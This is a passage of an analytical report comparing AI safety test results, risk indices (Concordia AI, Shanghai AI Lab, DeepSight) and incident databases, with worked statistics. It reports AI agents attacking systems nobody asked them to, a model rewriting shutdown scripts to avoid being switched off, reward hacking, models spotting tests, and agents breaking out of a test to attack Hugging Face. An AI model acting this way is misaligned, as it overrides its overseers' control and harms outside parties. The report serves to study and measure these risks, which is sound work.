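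| UK institute | GPT-6 before release, without cybersecurity filters | Completing an attack nobody requested | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 | Cheating to get a good score | 0.8% | – |

These results could all be correct. Gray Swan tested a later version and counted a different act. A model can refuse to fake a test result and still attack a stranger's software to finish its task properly. A model that scores well on the Safety Index could also do this, because the index uses harmful requests from users, and nobody asked for anything harmful in the institute's simulation.

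The conflict between OpenAI and the institute is sharper, since both tested whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its scope. Their tests may have differed in how they responded to requests for permission. If Astra asks before exceeding its scope, it will do well where the answer is no or where it has to wait for an answer, but badly where an automatic reply leaves the decision to it. Sol doesn't ask, so a firm answer wouldn't help it. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on situations closer to those in its own test. Either explanation would produce opposite rankings even if neither tester made an error.

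A test can also show a failure rate of 0% when the true rate is higher. If OpenAI had run its test 100 times without a failure, the true rate in that test could still be as high as about 3%. The result would be even weaker evidence about situations the test did not include.

The institute's 29.2% needs to be read just as carefully, because the test's designers used earlier incidents to build a situation in which models might go wrong. If, hypothetically, one ordinary run in 10,000 put Astra in a similar position, it would complete about 29 attacks in a million runs if nothing stopped it, and one or two if OpenAI's safeguards caught 95% of them. These estimates depend as much on the invented one in 10,000 as on the 29.2%. None of these testers measured how often such situations arise, which would require records of real use.

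Someone choosing between Astra and Sol can still take Astra's 29.2% and Sol's 48% as good reasons not to give either model unsupervised access to the open internet. The institute recommends sandboxing (running the model in a sealed environment) and monitoring in addition to OpenAI's filters, but warns that sandboxing and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

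### Missing details in developers' reports

Readers can at least learn that the institute tested a pre-release copy of Astra without its filters. Developers' reports often omit such details. A checklist called STREAM lists what a report should include about tests of whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to three of the most detailed reports at the time, those on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

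Of the 23 criteria they applied to the three reports, at least one report fully met eight and partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven. On any single test, the best result for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 out of 19 applicable criteria at least partly met, while Opus 4 managed 11 out of 23 and o3 managed 11 out of 20. These gaps each prevent a different comparison:

| Missing detail | Where it was missing | What a reader can't tell |
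|---|---|---|
| Experts' scores on the same test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whether the model does better than specialists |
| Margin of error on the virology test | o3, Opus 4 | Whether a small difference between models is real |
| A sample question | All three | What skill the test requires |
| Full account of how testers drew out the model's best performance | All three | Whether another laboratory would get the same score |
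| The result that would have disproved the conclusion | All three | Whether the model could have failed |

The exact form of a test can matter as much as its name. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its earlier model o1. In the form OpenAI used, the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder form that required them to find every correct answer. On that form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier form had probably reached its ceiling and hidden the improvement. If another developer reported 50% on "the virology test", a reader who didn't know which form was used could not tell whether its model was weaker or stronger than o3.

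The same problem affects comparisons with people. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google's results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They acknowledge that its advantage on the virology test is exaggerated, because the experts took the harder form of the test and Gemini took the easier one.

Developers have reasons to withhold some information about their tests. Publishing questions about weapons could help someone build one, and the test would be useless for a model trained on the published questions. Reed and colleagues answer that publishing a single example, with dangerous parts removed if necessary, would avoid most of these problems. That seems right for Anthropic's private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, where readers can't tell whether the questions required the model to recall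 facts or plan something.

STREAM also calls for developers to report which version of the model they tested and which safeguards were active. For Astra, these two details explain much of the apparent conflict, and testers can report them with almost no effort. A third detail, the limit on time and money for each run, determined which models could have passed Zero Energy.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti marked developers' reports against STREAM, a checklist that all three had helped write and whose development McCaslin had led. The reports came out before the checklist existed. To limit the effect of personal judgement, two of them usually marked each test independently before all three settled disagreements, and they let the companies comment before finalising the marks.

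### The testers' interests

NVIDIA and Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, wrote the list of risks behind the Safety Index. NVIDIA also helped Gray Swan develop 12 new benchmarks, and it makes the Nemotron models, which compete with the models that both projects rank. According to Infosecurity Magazine, NVIDIA expects to buy Hugging Face, another Safety Index partner, for $12.93 billion.

Nothing in the results suggests that NVIDIA got favourable treatment. Gray Swan ranked one of NVIDIA's models last on prompt injection and ranked the company among the worst on reward hacking. The Safety Index tests open models without filters, which also puts NVIDIA's open models at a disadvantage. Any influence the company had would more likely show in the choice of what to measure. For example, Nemotron's worst result was on prompt injection, a danger that an index of how models answer harmful requests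 largely misses. Artificial Analysis gives a reasonable public explanation for its choice of harms, but readers have reason to watch whether later versions add the hazards on which its partners do badly.

NVIDIA also released Model Risk Bench on the same day as the Safety Index. It combines the list of risks with tests and further training to correct the weaknesses the tests reveal. Its purpose is to help developers make a model safer, but they can also use it merely to raise the model's Safety Index score, much as xAI could have trained Grok for its test of lying.

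Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. This addresses the worry about NVIDIA's money better than it addresses Gray Swan's connection to OpenAI. Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's model came first on reward hacking. Google's success on prompt injection is some evidence that Gray Swan doesn't consistently favour OpenAI. An outside group could settle the question by rerunning the 25 scenarios.

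The projects are also not fully independent. Gray Swan and Scale AI are partners of the Safety Index, and Scale AI created one of its tests. If all three organisations found the same model safest, this would be weaker evidence than agreement between three unconnected groups.

FAR.AI sells no AI model, but it proposes that governments use its new standard for safeguards when they buy AI systems, so it gains influence if people accept its way of measuring safeguards. It keeps some of its attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for the test and for anyone to check the result. Socket, which criticised OpenAI for leaving the institute's findings out of its launch announcement, works in software security and benefits when customers worry about supply-chain attacks. The criticism is still fair, though OpenAI included independent findings of this kind in Astra's system card.

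The UK institute, AISI, has no product to sell, but it depends on developers for access to models before release. It describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, so either company could end that access, which gives AISI a reason to be lenient. Its report on Astra's unrequested attacks, which it published less than four weeks after OpenAI released the model, shows no sign of leniency.

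## Concordia AI's risk index and Shanghai AI Lab's risk zones

The organisations that tested Astra each compared a few models over a few months. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, have tried to rate many developers' models on one scale and follow them over time. Concordia AI gives each model a number, and the Lab uses green, yellow and red zones. The two organisations wrote the framework behind the zones together, so their efforts are not fully independent.

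### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each domain, a model gets a capability score for what it can do and a safety score for how well it behaves, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. For loss of control, Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning, since a dishonest model may misrepresent what it can do.

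The platform joins the two scores into a risk index, which is higher for models that are more capable and less safe. A simple formula of this kind, not necessarily the one Concordia AI uses, is:

index = capability × (1 − safety ÷ 100)

This resembles c × (1 − s) in the earlier formula for expected harm, with test scores in place of probabilities. Here it is applied to two invented models:

| | Capability | Safety | Index | Safety under a jailbreak | Index under a jailbreak |
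|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 9 | 40 | 54 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 16 | 10 | 36 |

Model A is more than twice as capable as Model B but has a lower risk index because its safety score is higher. If a jailbreak lowers both safety scores by 50 points, Model A has the higher index. The ranking therefore depends on whether the testers measured safety with ordinary requests or determined attacks.

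Concordia AI also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. This list is useful because it doesn't depend on the index's formula. The riskiest model under any index that rises with capability and falls with safety must be on it. In the first report, most models on the list were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They scored far higher than other models on capability and about the same on safety.

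The report's main finding was that the highest index recorded so far had risen within a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. A 50% higher index does not mean 50% more expected harm. Part of the rise for cyberattacks came from increased capability. For example, the top score on CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles, went from 25 to 40. Safeguards were often poor. In one test, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful biology requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

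The risk index varied widely between developers. The GPT and Claude models had a low index in every domain throughout the year. The index for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose and then fell for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risks. xAI's Grok models got sharply worse on loss of control, as did Tencent's Hunyuan models on biological risks.

### DeepSeek's model with and without guardrails

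In November 2026 Concordia AI published a much more detailed assessment of a single model. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) adds harmful manipulation to the platform's four domains and compares the model with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3 from Z.AI, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and GPT-5.6 Sol.

V4 Pro was less capable than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Concordia AI warns that a less capable model is not necessarily less risky in use. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails (extra protections around the model) improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biology.

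V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so attackers can run it without the guardrails. Concordia AI published results both with and without them, which is better than publishing only one set.

Without guardrails, V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. But Concordia AI often saw signs that the model recognised this kind of test, so either rate could be different in real use.

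DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the outcome. It could not review, revise or veto the findings. These terms were better than METR's for its review of Anthropic's misalignment rating, which Anthropic could have blocked, but Concordia AI had less access because it could only query the model from outside. Staff from Concordia AI and Z.AI, a competitor of DeepSeek, also wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* together (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Nothing in the results suggests that this connection helped Z.AI's GLM 5.3, but it is relevant when comparing that model with DeepSeek's.

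### How Shanghai AI Lab assigns a zone

Shanghai AI Lab's technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) starts with how a harm could happen, examining the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together. If a gang wants to disable a hospital's computers, for example, the gang is the threat source, an agent with hacking tools and open internet access is the deployment environment, and the ability to exploit flaws without expert help is the enabling capability. The attack needs all three. OpenAI's levels, by contrast, cover only the capability.

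The threat source need not be a criminal. In AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project page for the Lab's work, it depends on the kind of risk:

| Kind of risk | Threat source |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious people outside the system |
| Loss of control | The model's own tendency to undermine control |
| Accident | Human error or the model's misjudgement |
| Systemic | A mismatch between the technology and society's institutions |

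The Lab then draws two lines. The red line is an outcome that it considers unacceptable. The yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to that outcome, so it works as an early warning, much like Google's alert thresholds. The lines define the zones:

| Zone | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
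| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately reduced |

In July 2025 the Lab applied this scheme to 18 models and found none in a red zone.

| Risk area | Verdict in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
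| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion between agents | No zone |

The Lab reasonably assigns no zone to collusion, because it treats collusion as a systemic risk that it can't assess from a model's capability alone. Its rating for biological and chemical risks is precautionary, like some of OpenAI's levels, and is just as hard to interpret.

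A model's safety scores can also change without moving it to a different zone. The Lab noticed that newer models were gradually getting lower safety scores for cyberattacks, yet every model was green in that area. The instruction for the yellow zone also seems impossible to follow in many cases, because 13 of the 18 models were open-weight, and a developer can't control the deployment of a model that people have already downloaded.

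### What the latest version found

Version 1.5 of the technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. It covers 13 models available by the end of January, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The Lab updated five of its seven risk areas and deferred collusion and biological and chemical risks.

For cyberattacks, the Lab gave ten of the models 32 challenges in a test called PACEbench. A model has up to five tries at each. These are the results of the three models with the highest scores:

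| Challenge | Number | Weight | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw on one machine | 17 | 20% | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Several machines, usually including secure ones | 7 | 30% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| A chain of machines, each reached through the last | 5 | 30% | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| A flaw behind an up-to-date firewall | 3 | 20% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
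| **Total** | **32** | | **0.335** | **0.280** | **0.190** |

PACEbench is well designed because it includes secure machines as well as vulnerable ones. In many hacking tests, the model can assume its target has a flaw. The models did much worse when they had to work out which machines to attack.

The reporting is less careful. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but in their table Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 receive a third of the marks for that task. If the text is right, Claude Sonnet 4.5's total should be about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's about 0.21, which would leave GPT-5.2 barely ahead of Qwen3-max. They also name Seed-OSS-36B as the worst model, with 0.075, although Grok 4 scores only 0.012 in the table. A model also cannot score 0.067 on five pass-or-fail challenges, so the Lab seems to have given partial credit that its stated rule does not allow.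 These inconsistencies don't change which models scored highest, but they make small differences between scores unreliable.

Liu and colleagues also found that every model failed the longest attack chain, and concluded that planning an attack through a complex network was beyond current AI. That conclusion is out of date, because GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded on the UK institute's Zero Energy test.

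Much of version 1.5 covers the causes of risks and possible remedies, not ratings. For instance, models became dishonest in unrelated areas when 1% to 5% of the examples used for further training were bad. One training method cut the shift in models' opinions under persuasion by up to 62%. Reminding agents to be safe did little to stop them from picking up bad habits as they expanded their own memory and tools.

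The zones are much less prominent than in 2025, and the abstract of version 1.5 does not place any model in one. AI45Lab's *Safety Report*, a web summary of the same version, mentions strengths in robustness and alignment, along with some risks that need continued monitoring. All models were in the green zone for cyberattacks in July 2025, but these summaries don't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too.

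### The DeepSight ranking

The Lab also publishes a ranking with percentage scores, where higher is safer. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source set of tools for testing models' safety and examining their internal workings, and uses them to rate 14 models on nine dimensions of serious risk. The table shows five of the models and four of the dimensions.

| Model | Overall | Manipulation | Hazardous knowledge | Lying under pressure | AI research |
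|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 74.9 | 1.1 | 93.2 | 63.9 | 95.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 33.3 | 66.9 | 42.7 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.9 | 4.4 | 55.8 | 75.2 | 99.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.4 | 2.2 | 54.4 | 41.3 | 83.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 62.1 | 11.1 | 61.8 | 45.0 | 100 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking has the best overall score but the worst score on manipulation, tied with Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash. The overall score is the unweighted average of nine dimensions, so Kimi's 32-point deficit to GPT-4o on manipulation lowers its overall score by 3.6 points relative to GPT-4o. Its leads over GPT-4o on hazardous knowledge (26 points) and lying under pressure more than offset this, adding 2.9 and 2.4 points respectively.

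Zhang and colleagues call safety advantages "non-transferable" because a good result in one dimension doesn't guarantee a good result in another. For example, GLM-4.5-Air ranks last overall but ties for first on AI research. That tie means little, however, because the average score in that dimension is 96.7%.

All 14 models scored lowest on manipulation. If the Lab had ranked the models by their worst result, it would therefore have ranked them on this one test, which may be harder than the others. GPT-4o would have come first and Kimi joint last. The manipulation scores are all consistent with 90 test cases. If there were 90, Kimi behaved safely in one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four and GPT-4o in 30. The difference between Kimi and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to matter, but the difference between Kimi and GPT-4o is large enough to matter.

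### When a good score can make up for a bad one

Averaging makes sense when the scores measure the same danger. Three of DeepSight's dimensions test honesty, and a model may do badly on one because of an odd set of questions. The average of the three is probably a better guide to the model's honesty than any one score.

Adding up results also makes sense when the harms share a unit and no single loss would be a disaster. If a shop's new model makes $50,000 more in pricing errors a year but prevents $200,000 more in fraud, the shop is better off by $150,000.

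Concordia AI's index is based on the reasoning that a safeguard can offset a capability when it helps prevent the harm that capability could cause. The offset lasts only as long as the safeguard works, and the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much of the offset a jailbreak can remove.

None of these conditions holds for manipulation and hazardous knowledge. Someone who wants to use Kimi to deceive voters benefits from its weakness on manipulation, whatever it knows about viruses. Its 93% on hazardous knowledge protects other people from a different danger. When each risk could do severe harm, a minimum standard in every area is safer than an average. The Lab's zones come closer to this because they are assigned separately for each area, so a green for cyberattacks can't cancel a red for biology.

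### From model scores to a trend

The same question arises across models, since a trend has to summarise many of them. Suppose a platform rates three models in its first quarter, and a higher score means more danger. Three more models join in the next quarter, and the old scores stay the same.

| Quarter | Scores | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20, 30, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Second | 10, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 | 28.3 | 60 |

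The mean falls because two of the three new models are fairly harmless, and the maximum rises because the third has a higher risk score than any earlier model. A journalist could truthfully report either that average risk fell slightly or that the highest risk score rose by half.

The maximum is the better summary for misuse, because attackers can choose the weakest model, as FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out. The plain mean describes almost nobody's situation, because even for ordinary customers the average risk depends on how much people use each model. If the model that scores 60 handles half of all use and the other five handle a tenth each, the average weighted by use is 41. If it handles only 5% and the others share the rest equally, the average is about 24.

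Concordia AI's main trend line shows the highest risk index recorded so far. The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly plots the best performance to date on tests of ability. Such a line can never fall. If a developer withdrew a model that scored 60 and the next highest score was 40, the line would stay at 60. That is appropriate for an open-weight model, because copies remain in circulation, but it overstates the present danger if only the developer could run the model. The line can also rise because the platform tests more models, since each addition is another chance to find a high-scoring one.

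Concordia AI's figures therefore support the claim that the worst model it had tested by late 2025 was riskier than the worst a year earlier. They do not show that models in general had become riskier. The index fell for several Chinese developers' models, which suggests that some models had not.

Shanghai AI Lab summarised its 2025 results by the share of models in each zone. If the yellow line in the example were at 35, one model in three would be over it in the first quarter and two in six in the second. The share would stay the same even though the most dangerous model got much worse. Saying that "most models are green" describes the typical model but helps little if the reader is worried about the exceptions.

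*DeepSight* plots each model's manipulation score against its release date, which avoids having to summarize the scores by a mean or a maximum. Three models released between May 2024 and January 2025 scored 32% or 33%. Most models from the middle and later part of 2025 scored between 1% and 5%, but scores recovered in December, to 23% for GPT-5.2 and 28% for Gemini 3 Flash. The overall scores don't show this fall, because Kimi-K2-Thinking beats the much older GPT-4o overall. *DeepSight* links the fall to the spread of reasoning models, which averaged 11.6% on manipulation, while other models averaged about 30%. This is plausible, but the reasoning models were also mostly the newer ones, and 14 models are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from other changes in 2025.

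The Lab's two technical reports are even harder to compare, because none of the 18 models from July 2025 is among the 13 from February 2026, and the Lab added 17 cyberattack scenarios in between. A change in the scores could come from better models, harder tests or both. Running two or three of the old models through the new scenarios would show how much of the change came from the tests.

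## Incident databases and indices of accumulated evidence

Incident databases are built from reports of harm involving any model, whereas Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab draw their trends from test results. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI by Stanford University's institute HAI, relies on two of these databases. Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses AI models to fill its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor from the news. The two databases produce very different numbers.

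### How editors decide what counts

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020 and follows the example of CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. An incident in the database is an event in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm or near harm, and a report is a document about that event, such as a news article or court filing. By 2024 the database held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). That is about four reports per incident.

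The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors to ask about a possible incident. Did a specific event happen? Can the editor identify an AI system, even if only by its general type? Did the system help cause the harm? Was there real harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience? Does at least one source support the essentials? To answer the third question, editors consider whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. The system doesn't have to be the only or main cause. The database records what sources allege without investigating whether the allegations are true.

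A near miss counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is an incident, but if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, it usually isn't. This rule is sensible because otherwise there would be an entry every time a safeguard worked. But it makes the incident count a poor measure of propensity, since a model that often attempts harm but has an excellent filter can have as few recorded incidents as one that never attempts it.

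Incident databases also normally exclude failures that affect only a test environment. GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks at the UK institute would not qualify, because they affected no real system.

When a new report, lawsuit, recall or regulator's finding concerns a known event, the editor adds it to the existing incident. A separate event that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm is a "variant" of the earlier one. Without a rule like this, editors would have to research every wrong match by a facial recognition system from the beginning. For a coordinated campaign, such as a series of fake political videos, editors may create one incident for the whole campaign and another for a part of it that has its own victim or consequences. The total can therefore include both a campaign and part of that campaign, although Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to create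 an entry for every post or target.

Editors date an incident by when the harm happened, if they can establish that date. The break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 would therefore be dated January. Totals for past years keep changing as such cases come to light.

The database includes incidents of low severity. A false citation in a court filing can qualify even if the lawyer later corrects it, and it adds as much to the yearly total as a fatal crash. Weighting incidents by severity would help, but only where people can judge the harm consistently. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, distinguishes tangible harm, such as an injury or damaged property, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly. Tangible harm is easier to detect, so data on it is more consistent. A trend in car crashes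 is therefore probably more reliable than a trend in biased decisions.

Each entry has separate fields for the system, its developer, whoever used it and whoever was harmed. Editors must not assume that ChatGPT wrote something just because ChatGPT is popular. If the sources don't name the system, the editor enters a general class, such as "large language models". Because of this caution, some incidents can't be traced to a model. Even a named product may have changed completely since the incident, and Atherton and McGregor warn against assuming that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026.

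### How the OECD's monitor sorts the news

The OECD's monitor draws on Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then discards the groups that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI plausibly could have led to harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the majority label. If two of three articles about an "incident" describe only a hazard, the monitor relabels the event as a hazard.

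When an event enters the monitor, another model, o3-mini, uses three articles from different outlets to write a summary and assign a severity, a type of harm and a country. The severity label therefore reflects early coverage and may be too low if the damage turns out to be worse. The OECD's example fields also include the industry and the people affected, but not the AI model involved in the event.

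To find duplicates, the OECD's monitor picks out the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, then uses the o3-mini model to check whether any of them belongs with the new event. The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD accepts that later ones "are likely to be misclassified as a separate event". If a victim sues a year after an accident, an editor at the AI Incident Database would add the lawsuit to the existing entry, but the OECD's monitor could count it as a new event.

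Automation lets the monitor cover many languages and far more news than a few editors could read, but the OECD does not independently verify the articles, and the models that sort them make mistakes. In November 2024 the OECD also replaced its older machine-learning techniques, and it has been relabelling earlier events to match the new method. Until it finishes, part of any rise or fall across that date could come from the change of method.

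### The latest totals

These are the figures that Stanford HAI published in 2026. The latest full year is 2025.

| Source | Period | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2024 | 233 |
| AI Incident Database | 2025 | 362 |
| OECD monitor | January 2026, its highest month | 435 |
| OECD monitor | Monthly average over six months | 326 |

The AI Incident Database's annual count stayed below 100 until 2022, and has since risen by 55% in a single year. The OECD's monitor recorded more incidents in January 2026 than the database did in all of 2025. At a rate of 326 a month, the monitor would record about 3,900 incidents a year, almost eleven times the database's 2025 count.

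Both counts rose sharply, which is some evidence that the increase doesn't come from a quirk of one method. But both depend heavily on the press, so they would rise if journalists wrote more about AI, even if nothing else changed. The increase was less consistent in a survey of business leaders that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

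### Counting the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face over several days. Nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. There are at least three ways to count this:

| What is counted | Number | What it helps to measure |
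|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 1 | How often developers fail to contain their agents |
| Participating agents | About 700 | How far the behaviour spread within one test |
| Press reports | As many as outlets published | How much attention the breach received |

The breach is one incident under the AI Incident Database's rules because the agents acted together against the same target. In a year otherwise like 2025, it would raise the total from 362 to 363. If each participating agent had its own entry, the total would be 1,062, and two-thirds of the year's incidents would come from a single event.

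Press reports are even less suitable as a unit. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026), NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* and a Common Dreams article all mentioned the breach while discussing wider fears of AI. All three came out long after the four days in which the OECD's monitor collects coverage of an event, so the monitor could have recorded any of them as a new hazard.

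Retelling can also introduce errors. Tang wrote that the model had gone after the answers to its test, but METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. Someone who read only the three later articles would know less about the breach than someone who had read METR's account.

The number of agents is more informative, and it is tempting to divide 700 by 1,200 and say that an OpenAI agent has a 58% propensity to join such an attack. But the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, so many of them probably joined because others had. Statisticians adjust for this kind of dependence with a formula:

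effective number of agents = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between the behaviour of any two of them. If ρ is 0, the agents behave independently and all 1,200 count. If ρ is only 0.01, they count as about 92 independent agents, and if it is 0.5, as about two. Nobody has published ρ for this breach, but the agents communicated so much that it was probably well above zero. The 58% describes one group of agents on one occasion and is a poor estimate of what an agent would do alone.

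### Why a count needs exposure

Suppose AI agents cause 100 incidents in a billion runs one year, and 200 incidents in three billion runs the next.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 200 | Doubled |
| Runs (billions) | 1 | 3 | Tripled |
| Incidents per billion runs | 100 | 67 | Fell by a third |

The agents now cause fewer incidents per run, but they have harmed twice as many people. An official planning compensation for victims needs the total number of incidents, while a customer deciding whether to start a run needs the rate per run.

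The same arithmetic applies to the 55% rise in the AI Incident Database's total. If people used AI 55% more in 2025 than in 2024, and the editors recorded the same share of incidents in both years, the rate of incidents per use did not change. If use doubled, the rate fell by more than a fifth. The database has no figure for AI use, so a reader cannot tell which happened.

The share of incidents that reach a database matters just as much. The count depends on three things:

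recorded incidents = N × r × d

N is the number of runs, r is the rate of incidents per run, and d is the share of incidents that someone reports and an editor accepts. Suppose N doubled between 2024 and 2025, and d rose by a fifth because journalists paid more attention. If r had stayed the same, the count would have risen by 140%. Since it rose by only 55%, r would have fallen by about 35% (1.55 ÷ 2.4 = 0.65). These growth figures are invented, but they show that the count can rise while safety improves considerably. It can equally rise while safety worsens, if use grows slowly or victims become less likely to come forward.

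Aviation can measure deaths against the amount of travel, because airlines know how far their passengers fly and a fatal airliner crash is hard to hide. According to the AI Incident Database's website, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. AI use has no obvious equivalent to the passenger mile, since one run of an agent that manages a company's servers involves far more opportunity for harm than one request for a recipe. AI failures can also be hard to detect, and a fabricated citation may go unnoticed for years.

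Comparisons between companies also need a measure of exposure, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against treating the database's counts as comparative safety rates. They add that a company may have a high count because it sells many products, or because editors attached its name to incidents too freely in the past. Its count may also change when an editor merges two duplicate names.

### How far an incident should change a belief

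An evidence index is supposed to turn incidents and other findings into a judgement about risk. Probability theory has a rule for this, Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. For example, someone might give a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that most leading AI agents would attack an outside system if a faulty test let them reach one. Suppose a breach has a 60% chance of happening within a year if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 6, so a breach changes the odds to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

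Now suppose this person reads three articles about the same breach and multiplies the odds by 6 each time. The odds become 54 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. This is a mistake, because newspapers will write about a breach that has happened whether or not the hypothesis is true. Each later article has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should leave the odds unchanged. For each new item, the person should ask how much more likely it would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false, given everything already known.

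Breaches involving other companies' models are harder to count as separate evidence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported hacking incidents since July, according to Common Dreams, and Meta has had a breach too. The Google and Meta breaches both happened in tests run by Irregular, which also built the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems. Breaches by two developers' models are more separate as evidence than two articles about the same breach. But if Irregular used similar instructions, targets and network settings for Google and Meta, the same weakness in the tests could have led to both breaches.

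Suppose Meta's breach comes first and has a likelihood ratio of 6. An observer then knows that something in these tests can cause a breach, so a breach by Google's model is less surprising even if the hypothesis is false. If the probability of this second breach is now 75% when the hypothesis is true and 50% when it is false, its likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

| | If the breaches were independent | If they may share a cause |
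|---|---|---|
| Before either breach | 20% | 20% |
| After Meta's breach | 60% | 60% |
| After Google's breach | 90% | 69% |

An incident database would probably record two incidents here, because two different systems were involved. That count is correct, but the second incident should change an observer's belief much less than the first.

The connection between the breaches also makes them stronger evidence that Irregular's tests were badly contained, because breaches by different companies' models all happened in one firm's tests. But if Irregular runs most of the industry's hacking tests, most breaches will happen in its tests even if it is more careful than its competitors. Judging the firm would require knowing how many tests it ran and how often other testers had breaches.

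### IMD's AI Safety Clock

IMD, a Swiss business school, publishes an evidence index in the form of a clock. It is based on the Doomsday Clock, which symbolises the danger of nuclear war. Midnight marks the point when "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that acts without human oversight and could do significant harm, becomes dangerous for humanity.

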